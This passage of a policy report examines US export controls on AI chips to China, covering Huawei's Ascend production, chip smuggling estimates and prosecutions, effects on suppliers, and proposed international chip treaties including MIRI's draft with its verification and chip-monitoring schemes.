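| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

If each Ascend 950 counts as half an H100, the chips with foreign HBM account for about 43% of Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei depended more on foreign components in 2025. Engineers who took apart a 910C, Huawei's leading chip that year, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei's 2025 output is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do alone.

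DeepSeek has nevertheless moved some of its work to Huawei's chips. The company said in December 2026 that Ascend 950s already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. It also plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to unnamed people cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Those chips would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what Horinger has now, and use half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

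Training on Ascend chips has been harder. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Training on Chinese chips may have become easier since then. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim and several others.

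### Memory, lithography and stockpiles

Before the United States restricted HBM in December 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and on two Chinese makers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

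Epoch AI modelled what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. Nvidia's lead in output is the product of two gaps, one in usable HBM and one in the computing power that each company builds around a gigabyte of it:

2026: 73 × 2.7 = about 200 times,

2028: 11 × 9 = about 100 times.

More Chinese memory would help Huawei a great deal, but Nvidia's faster chips would cancel most of the gain. Huawei would make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if it smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would make only about 11% as much as Nvidia.

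These forecasts cover only Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get 65% of CXMT's HBM in 2028, with the rest going to designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba. If those other designers used their HBM as efficiently as Huawei, China's total would be about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

Lithography limits the processors. Without EUV machines, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should add about 20%. Huawei can make up for this with larger pieces of silicon, but those are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of pieces that work is roughly

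yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area).

Huawei cut its die size from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm² between the 910C and the 950, probably to get more working chips from SMIC. At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 45% of the smaller dies would work, compared with 26% of the larger ones.

Chinese chipmakers also bought chipmaking equipment before export controls took effect. The industry association SEMI recorded equipment sales in China of about $28 billion in 2022, $37 billion in 2023 and nearly $50 billion in 2024. Some of the additional equipment went to plants that make older chips, but the timing fits a rush to buy before each new restriction.

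### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody has counted the AI chips that reached China illegally. The three main public estimates are:

| Source | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

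The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate that smuggled chips provided between 1% and 40% of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a median estimate of 10%. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended this estimate through 2025.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. One was to add up the alleged cases, reduce the sum for claims that might be false, and scale it up for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The other was to multiply the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by the volume each might handle, which gave 700,000.

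The first method's estimate depends mostly on the share of smuggling that outsiders detect. Epoch AI's median for that share is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%. At 25%, a total of 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents implies about 130,000 in genuine detected cases. The same cases would imply a total of 1.3 million if outsiders detect only 10% of the trade, and about 165,000 if they detect 80%.

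The second method borrows its main assumptions from CNAS, as ChinaTalk's estimate does, so the similar results are weaker evidence than they seem. Still, smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's computing power at the end of 2025 even under Epoch AI's low figure, and more than half under its high figure.

Trade statistics provide separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so importers there have less reason to hide them. But two countries' records of the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons, as the figures on Russia's imports showed.

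### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed inquiry

Two cases account for almost 90% of the chips in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In the first, federal prosecutors in March 2026 charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and two other men with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to China. The indictment specified only $510 million worth as having reached China, though other passages implied that most of the $2.5 billion worth had.

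The second case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. About 50,000 chips are unaccounted for, though this does not prove that they went to China. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that US officials confirmed a criminal investigation in November 2026. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the officials said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

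On 8 December prosecutors connected the two cases by adding a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, to the Super Micro indictment. They accused him of financing server purchases for Megaspeed and coordinating shipments to China. Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, reports that the alleged recipients include a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial. Farrell (2026), in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, reports that one of his two original co-defendants signed a plea agreement in September. The Justice Department describes the other co-defendant and Shao as fugitives.

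The new indictment also complicates the estimates. In April, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the buyer in the Super Micro case as separate companies with separate chips. If both counts include some of the same chips, Epoch's total of known allegations is too high.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law. Some chips have reached buyers that the United States specifically meant to exclude, as Yang (2026) reported in November in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

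### What the sellers lost

Nvidia's accounts show that a licence requirement quickly ended its H20 sales in China. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, it sold none there, and its H20 revenue was $4 billion lower than in the previous quarter, even though it sold about $650 million worth elsewhere. But customers outside China replaced nearly all of the lost revenue. Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing fell only 1% from the previous quarter, to $33.8 billion, and was 50% higher than a year earlier, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

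Earlier rules had cost Nvidia less because it could redesign its chips. Gregory Allen of CSIS told a congressional committee that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year between the first chip rule, in October 2022, and its revision.

Toolmakers expected large losses, which were slow to arrive. In October 2022 Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines, predicted that the new rules would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023. Its competitor Applied Materials expected a similar loss. But Applied's sales to China held at about $7 billion in its 2023 financial year and rose to about $10 billion in 2024. ASML's annual reports show China's share of its revenue rising from 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024, then falling to 27% in 2025. The companies sold fewer of their best machines to advanced plants in China, but more of their older models to customers who were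 worried about the next rule. Some of those customers were buying machines they would otherwise have bought in later years.

American export statistics for chipmaking equipment look worse, partly because American toolmakers also ship from plants in Asia, and those sales count as other countries' exports.

In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Crosignani, Han and other economists connected with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York measured a wider effect. They used supply-chain records to find American firms whose Chinese customers had come under export controls, then compared these suppliers with similar firms before and after each announcement. Over about 20 days, the affected suppliers' shares fell 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict, an average loss of $857 million in market value per company and $130 billion in total.

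The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not under controls, and the researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced them with customers in the United States or friendly countries. Bank lending to the suppliers fell, as did their profits and employment. The share prices measure the losses investors expected, which may differ from actual losses. The study also came out too early to cover most of the AI boom, when companies such as Nvidia found plenty of other customers.

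### Korean plants and Southeast Asian buyers

Samsung makes roughly 40% of its NAND flash memory in the Chinese city of Xi'an, and SK hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM in Wuxi. The equipment rule of October 2022 could have stopped both plants from getting American tools and parts. BIS gave the companies a one-year exemption, then made it open-ended in 2023. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the exemption at the end of the year, then replaced it with annual licences for 2026. BIS said it meant to keep the plants running but not to let them expand or upgrade. The controls have therefore not interrupted Korean production in China, though each company now has to plan decades of factory operation under licences that last only a year.

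Buyers in Southeast Asia have faced more uncertainty than outright loss of supply. American policy towards Malaysia, for example, changed three times between January 2025 and November 2026. These buyers cannot easily turn to Chinese suppliers, because for now Huawei has few chips to offer them. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company put its overseas sales on hold. A Malaysian data centre without an American licence may therefore have to wait or buy uncontrolled chips.

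### The AI boom and the memory shortage

The AI investment boom explains most of the scarcity in 2026. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and each chip needs memory. Nvidia takes an estimated 52% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which leaves fewer wafers for ordinary memory. Even so, Nvidia is reducing the memory in its next flagship chip because memory is expensive and in short supply.

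The controls have both eased and worsened the shortage. Barring China from buying HBM leaves more for everyone else. But the equipment controls slow the growth of CXMT and YMTC, and the licence terms keep Samsung and SK hynix from expanding in China, so the world has less ordinary memory than it otherwise might. CXMT is also moving wafers to HBM for Huawei. Without the controls, South Korean factories would probably make that HBM instead, and would waste fewer wafers.

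Nobody has published a convincing estimate of the controls' net effect on supply. The equipment rules date from 2022 and the HBM ban from 2024, when memory was still easy to buy, which suggests that the AI boom is the main cause of the shortage. Lifting the HBM ban would, if anything, make the shortage worse outside China at first, since Huawei would become a large new customer.

### A preserved lead or faster substitution

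Supporters say the controls preserve the American lead in computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 matches an H100 in arithmetic speed, so these exports would provide 3.4 times as much computing power as Huawei's estimated output for the year. The Council also claims that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half of Nvidia's output. That is much harder to accept, because Epoch AI's figures imply that a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output.

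The lead alone does not show that the controls work, because American companies also spend far more on data centres. Sales of the H20 give a rough idea of what the controls contributed. Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents for it, or some $82,000 for each. The H100s in several smuggling cases had a manufacturer's price of about $25,000. At that price the same money would have bought

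18,000,000,000 / 25,000 = 720,000 H100s.

The controls thus left these buyers with around 500,000 fewer H100-equivalents, equal to more than 40% of China's legal stock at the end of 2025. This estimate overstates the loss, because it leaves out the H20's fast memory and Nvidia might not have had that many H100s to sell, but even half that loss would be large.

More chips do not guarantee better models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year and argued that the American advantage lay in total computing power, which determines how widely a country can use AI. On that view, the controls limit the number of users and experiments China can support more than the quality of its best model.

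Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Huawei's output nearly doubled in 2026, and CXMT's HBM capacity is growing sixfold in a year. Chinese AI companies that have to use Ascends also find faults in Huawei's software, which helps its engineers fix them. Epoch AI considers this a plausible way for Huawei to catch up in software but sees only early signs of it. Chinese companies still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, but the production figures do not support this.

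China also wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It set up its main state investment fund for chips in 2014, and in 2025 its officials discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington had allowed them. China would have replaced some foreign chips with its own anyway. The controls probably made this more urgent, while the restrictions on machines and memory made it harder.

Huawei does not currently have enough chips to fill its orders in China, so letting Nvidia sell more there would take little business from it in the short run. This weakens the argument that Nvidia's sales hold Huawei back, though a steady supply of Nvidia chips could still discourage investment in Chinese factories over several years.

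Both sides of the dispute expect Chinese production to rise, so a rise would not settle it. A better test would be to compare types of chipmaking machine that came under controls with similar types that did not, and see where Chinese toolmakers gained market share faster. Large deliveries of H200s would provide another test. If Chinese companies then cancelled Ascend orders and CXMT slowed its HBM expansion, that would show the controls had been driving substitution. Chinese policy was probably the stronger cause if the orders and investment continued. Researchers could also take apart Ascend chips made in 2027, when the stockpiled memory should be gone. If the chips contained only Chinese parts and Huawei were making far more of them than Epoch AI forecasts, the controls would be preserving much less of a lead than they seem to now.

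## 2023 to 2026: proposed agreements and why none is binding

Lawyers and researchers have written the detailed proposals for a treaty on advanced chips, and they disagree about what it should do. The technology lawyer André Brunel, writing for the defence news site C4ISRNET in February 2024, wants a binding agreement among chip-producing allies to deny chips to common adversaries. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, members would deny the best chips to any state that did not meet international safety rules. Shivam Kumar, in his essay on Völkerrechtsblog, wants rules that limit denial. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would use control over chips to enforce limits on AI development. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence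 Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival.

| Proposal | Members | Main duty | Inspection | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding Wassenaar treaty | United States, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan | Export chip technology to four target countries only if no member objects | None described | None described |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip-producing states first, then any state that meets the safeguards | Withhold large quantities of the best AI chips from all other states | A chip registry, audits and a new international AI agency | No chips until the state complies |
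| Limits on denial | Supplier states and the states they restrict | Publish the criteria, involve affected states and allow a review | None described | None described |
| MIRI draft | United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Limit AI training and put nearly all AI chips under monitoring | Permanent monitoring of data centres, and inspections of suspected sites | Sanctions, surrender of chips and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes |

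### Binding suppliers to deny chips

Brunel doubts that Washington can keep persuading export-driven economies to give up sales to China. The treaty he proposes would let each member veto another's exports of chip technology to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. CoCom's members had the same veto, but it was not legally binding. Brunel expects American chip companies to support the treaty because their foreign competitors would face the same limits. Two thirds of the US Senate would have to approve it, which he considers difficult but possible.

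Allies that hesitate to copy American controls for commercial reasons have the same reasons not to sign the treaty. A defender of the treaty could answer that each member could veto the others' sales, including American ones. If the treaty had been in force in January 2026, the United States would have needed Dutch and Japanese consent to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. The Dutch government, which had already restricted ASML, could have refused. This veto makes the treaty more attractive to the allies, but it also gives Washington a reason to avoid it.

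Taiwan's membership raises a legal problem because none of the other five governments recognises it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a precedent for getting round this. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear plants under a three-way agreement with the United States.

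Belfield proposes building the Secure Chips Agreement in four phases. Suppliers would first give each top AI chip a unique identity and record its owners in a registry. The registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would then check the chain of custody. In the third phase, new chips would carry security features, such as a way to verify their location. Members would not withhold chips from states outside the system until the last phase. The agreement would not affect most of the industry, because top AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

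Withholding chips would give states a reason to smuggle them, make their own or find ways to train AI with less computing power. Belfield replies that American controls already create these incentives, and that most assessments found little smuggling. The controls still create these incentives, and a registry should make smuggling harder, but the finding of little smuggling is out of date. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips provided about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025.

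Belfield also expects critics to say of the agreement, as they do of the NPT, that it divides the world into states that may have a technology and states that may not. China could see it as one more hostile measure. Belfield answers that existing controls gave China no way to regain access, whereas under the agreement a state that passed the safety checks could buy chips again. This offer is weaker now than it was in 2024, because China can apply to buy H200s without accepting any international inspection of its AI companies.

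### Limiting denial

Kumar's complaint concerns the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since repealed. Under the rule, a government that objected to the group the United States had assigned it to had no right to an explanation, no appeal and no international forum. The five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 are in a similar position. They can submit comments but cannot take the decision to a neutral body.

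In an essay on Völkerrechtsblog, Kumar calls for restrictions to have at least a principled, public basis, a say for the affected states in setting it, and some procedure for review. He acknowledges the main objection, which is that public criteria would still sort countries into favoured and restricted groups, and the states with the most technology would have the most influence over the criteria. He replies that unequal shared rules can still be an improvement, as when Wassenaar replaced CoCom, published its control lists and admitted more states.

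The example supports only a modest version of the argument, because China can read Wassenaar's published lists but has no say over them and no right to buy anything on them. A stronger agreement would need a body that could order a supplier to change its decision, and Kumar concedes that powerful states have almost no wish to create one.

### Using chips to verify limits on AI

Unlike the others, MIRI's draft aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until researchers know how to make it safe. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors to approve any run above 10²². Companies would have to stop training at a scale that several had already reached, including DeepSeek, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for its V3 model in 2024.

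Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared data centre and register its chips. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because so few chips take a long time to reach the training limits. At half their peak 8-bit speed, they perform

16 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

The chips allowed under MIRI's limit would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The American rule of November 2026 lets a foreign data centre provide 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence, and these could reach 10²⁴ in about 15 days. MIRI's limit is much lower because it is meant to stop dangerous training everywhere, while the American rule is meant to slow China.

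The draft would also have inspectors follow each AI chip from the factory to its data centre. Members could normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders, so access to chips would be a reward for joining. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a state might join, build its own chip factories and then leave.

The hardest problem is how the United States and China could each know that the other had not hidden chips. Any member of the treaty could request an inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to allow access within 24 hours if the treaty's Executive Council agreed unanimously. The two countries are the council's founding members, so each could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues expect both to rely on their own satellites, spies and informants as well. A member with credible evidence of a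 serious breach could act alone, even by attacking a data centre, and the council would review the attack afterwards. The United States and China would find this hard to accept because both are nuclear powers.

Larger data centres are harder for a state to hide. Scher and colleagues think one with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to conceal and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect searches to become quite difficult below 100. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) adds that smuggled chips leave few sales records, and that governments might refuse to open military data centres or might stockpile chips before a ban. Barnett also works at MIRI and helped write the draft, so his assessment is not independent, but it identifies weaknesses in a plan he supports.

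Cut-offs help verification by leaving inspectors fewer chips to find in China, but they also encourage smuggling and Chinese chipmaking, which make it harder. Barnett lists untracked chips and a wider spread of chip factories among the developments that could make verification impossible.

Better technology could reduce the need for inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or limiting what chips do. Some already work if the owner cooperates. In one set of tests, software that analysed power use, network traffic and chip activity recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an owner who disguises the work.

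Meters inside the chip could count its operations directly. One design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. On an H100, which has 80 billion, they would use at most

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

of the transistors. Space on the chip is therefore not the obstacle, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become common enough, or five and a half to eight years in all. A treaty signed in 2026 would have to start with cameras, seals and resident inspectors.

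Ansari thinks the hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering. That may satisfy the inspectors, but the chip's owner also worries about being cut off. MIRI's draft allows for remote switches that let the Executive Council disable chips, and such switches could also be used for a cut-off. China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about this possibility in 2025.

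### Testing the explanations

Any explanation for the missing chip treaty should also be consistent with the treaties that governments have signed.

The best explanation for why no treaty limits denial is that states fear losing leverage. China used rare earths to win relief from the affiliates rule, and the United States gave up its H20 ban in a dispute about magnets. A duty to keep supplying would have taken these bargaining tools from both countries. Even a duty to give notice would weaken denial, because buyers could use the warning to stockpile. A treaty requiring denial would also reduce leverage, because suppliers could no longer lift a control in exchange for something they wanted.

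The need for the target's consent is a much weaker explanation. CoCom's members did not ask the Soviet Union before restricting exports to it, and Brunel's allies would not need to ask China. A target would presumably gladly sign a treaty that limited how far it could be denied chips. Its consent is essential only for an agreement like MIRI's draft, which would require China to open its own data centres to inspection.

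Governments may see no need for a treaty to make denying chips lawful, because trade law's security exception already gives them considerable room to do so. However, the exception gives a government no assurance that other suppliers will also refuse to sell. States negotiated the NPT even though they were already free to refuse to sell uranium before 1968. The exception therefore makes a treaty less urgent, but it does not explain why chip suppliers have not sought that assurance.

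Treaties with fixed limits have difficulty keeping up with fast-moving technology. BIS had to rewrite its 2022 chip limits after a year, and a treaty could not change that quickly if parliaments had to ratify each revision. Negotiators usually solve this by putting technical details in an annex that members can change more easily. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) added Novichok nerve agents to its lists in 2019 without ratifying the treaty again. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a limit immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change.

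Software is harder to control than chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year. After three years it would have fallen 27-fold, so work that once took 16 H100s two years would take them 27 days. Barnett cites estimates as high as 60-fold a year, which would cut the two years to 12 days after one year. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on AI methods and chip design, which makes their treaty more consistent but much harder to accept.

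They also assumed in August 2025 that existing models were not capable enough to require close monitoring of how people used them. That assumption is now more than a year old, and if it no longer holds, inspectors would have to monitor chips that only run finished models. A few chips are enough to run one.

Governments have sometimes signed treaties despite poor verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied against adding a verification system in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme despite the convention, so governments have good reason to want checks when cheating would put them in danger. Verification matters a great deal for MIRI's draft but little for a treaty among suppliers, because a Dutch government could hardly let one of ASML's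 newest machines go to China without its partners noticing.

The allies' different commercial interests are the main obstacle to a treaty that requires denial. The Dutch government and its supporters in the EU opposed the MATCH Act because it would impose the kind of uniform controls that Brunel wants them to accept by treaty. Washington also has less reason than it did in CoCom's time to offer allies a veto in exchange, because the foreign direct product rule already covers many of their companies' sales and the United States can change it without asking them.

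### What arms treaties have that chips lack

| | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Arms Trade Treaty (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | About 190 | 193 | 118 |
| Main rule | Most members give up nuclear weapons; suppliers require safeguards on nuclear material | No member may have chemical weapons | Exporters must refuse arms sales they know would be used for atrocities |
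| What a restricted state gains | Access to civilian nuclear technology | The same ban applies to everyone | No direct benefit for the refused buyer |
| Checks | IAEA inspections | International inspections, including at short notice | National reports |
| United States | Party | Party | Signed, never ratified |
| China | Party | Party | Party |

The NPT is the usual model for a chip treaty because uranium, like chips, has civilian and military uses. The United States and the Soviet Union could negotiate it because both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and it let both keep their own. With chips, the two leading powers are each other's main targets. The NPT also gives something in return to the states it restricts. Belfield copies this feature, but existing national controls include nothing comparable.

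Nuclear inspectors also have a more stable measure. They treat uranium as highly enriched if at least 20% of it is the isotope uranium-235, and the significance of that percentage doesn't change from year to year. A computing limit that covers only the best chips today may cover ordinary ones in a decade.

The CWC depends on agreement that nobody should have chemical weapons. Few governments think the same of AI chips, and those that want to deny them to a rival are usually buying more for themselves. The CWC also restricts trade in some chemicals with states that have not joined, so American chemical companies supported ratification to avoid losing sales. A chip treaty could win industry support in the same way only if membership opened markets for Nvidia and ASML, and Brunel's treaty would mostly close them.

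The Arms Trade Treaty is closer to chip controls in form because it covers sales instead of possession, although it does not cover dual-use goods. Each government judges the risk of a sale for itself, and nobody inspects the buyer. The treaty has 118 parties, so an export treaty is possible without strong enforcement and without the United States and Russia, two of the largest arms exporters. A chip treaty could not start without the United States, because most of the leading chip designers would be outside it and Washington could still restrict many of the members' own sales.

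The best chips are easier to monitor than nuclear material in one respect, because very few factories make them. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Scher and colleagues think that two or three plants may run the TSMC process behind most AI chips. A new inspection agency could therefore cover much of the world's AI chip production with a small staff, if governments let it in.

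### Restraint without a treaty

Two governments that can hurt each other may hold back even if no court can punish them. Suppose one controls chips and the other controls magnets. Each year, each decides whether to keep supplying the other, and the payoffs (invented here to show the logic) are as follows:

- if both supply, each gets R = 3;
- if both cut off supplies, each gets P = 1;
- if only one cuts off the other, it gets T = 5 and the other gets −4.

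In a single year, cutting the other side off is always better, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than −4. Repetition can change this. Let w be the weight a government gives to next year, so that w = 0.6 means a payoff next year counts 60% as much as the same payoff now. Suppose also that each government supplies the other until the other cuts it off, and then never supplies it again. Supplying forever is worth

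R + wR + w²R + ... = R / (1 − w).

Cutting off the other side now brings T once and P every year afterwards:

T + wP / (1 − w).

Restraint is at least as good if R / (1 − w) ≥ T + wP / (1 − w). Multiplying by 1 − w and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The threshold is 2 / 4 = 0.5 when T = 5 and 6 / 8 = 0.75 when T = 9. A government with w = 0.6 values restraint at 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 in both cases. It values a cut-off at 6.5 when T = 5, so it holds back, but at 10.5 when T = 9, so it imposes one. T might rise this much if officials came to believe that a few years' lead in AI could decide the military balance.

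Harsher retaliation has the opposite effect. If mutual cut-offs hurt each side enough to lower P from 1 to −3, and T = 9, the threshold falls to 6 / 12 = 0.5. This may be why China's rare earth controls made the United States more willing to agree to a truce. By the same logic, restraint could weaken as each country finds substitutes, because a breakdown would then hurt less.

The truce of 2025 looks somewhat like this bargain. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists a Chinese promise to end retaliation against American chip companies alongside the promises on rare earths, and the United States suspended its affiliates rule. But The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments extended the truce by only two months. Short extensions can work if both sides expect more of them. If both knew that a period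 was the last, neither would have future supplies to protect, and in the model each would cut the other off. Each would expect this, and so would have reason to cut the other off a period earlier.

The model has two equal players, while real cut-offs involve allies, companies and countries with very unequal needs. It allows only full supply or none, and its players never resume cooperation after a breach, though the United States and China have done so repeatedly. It also assumes that each side can recognise a cut-off at once. When Chinese officials took weeks over magnet licences in 2025, foreign buyers could not easily tell a deliberate restriction from slow paperwork. Even without penalties, a treaty could help by defining a cut-off and setting deadlines for licences.

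### The AI diplomacy of 2026

Governments discussed AI safety much more in 2026, but the main initiatives have not produced rules on access to chips. When Trump visited Beijing in May, the two sides mainly maintained their existing truce, and the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* noted no new export controls. Sinolytics' *What the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing delivered for business* found no clear plan for export controls in the official statements. It adds that Chinese buyers had paused H200 orders on guidance from Beijing, so China was not seeking all the chips it could already get.

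At their Washington summit in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its statement addressed only the American supply problem, saying that work would continue on returning rare earth shipments to "appropriate levels".

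After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump said that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what these would be. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports no breakthrough on chip controls or rare earths. Trump also said that day he opposed strong regulations to "control and suppress" superintelligence, which would seem to rule out a treaty like MIRI's for now. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

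The UN and British initiatives are at an earlier stage. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later, Britain proposed a "Manchester Compact" for its 2027 G20 presidency. The UK Prime Minister's Office named four subjects for it: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Access to chips is not among them, although negotiators could still add it.

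According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), supplier states did discuss protecting AI technology that month in a new Pax Silica declaration, which created five working groups but imposed no immediate trade restrictions.

The US–China incident channel may be the most useful of these beginnings. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Washington and Beijing could use the channel, or one like it, to warn each other of new export controls and explain what they cover. Neither government has announced a plan to do so.
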